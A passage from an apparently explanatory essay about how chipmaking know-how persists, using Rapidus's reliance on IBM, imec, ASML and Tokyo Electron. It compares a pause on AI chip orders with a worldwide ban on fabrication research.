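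Success in Hokkaido would also depend on know-how that others had kept in use. Rapidus could get a process from IBM, training at imec, EUV machines from ASML and coating machines from Tokyo Electron because TSMC, Samsung and Intel had kept buying from the industry while Japan was absent from leading-edge chipmaking. The Korean memory makers relied on outsiders in the same way in the 1980s, as did GlobalFoundries when it licensed Samsung's 14-nanometre process.

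A pause that only reduced AI orders would leave most of these sources in place. If TSMC kept making phone processors and developing A14, a company that had dropped out could try to come back as Rapidus has, if somebody paid for it. A worldwide ban on fabrication research would stop the work in Albany, at imec and at TSMC. Companies could keep their old records and patents, but after ten or fifteen years they would have to rebuild their development teams without a working team anywhere to train them.
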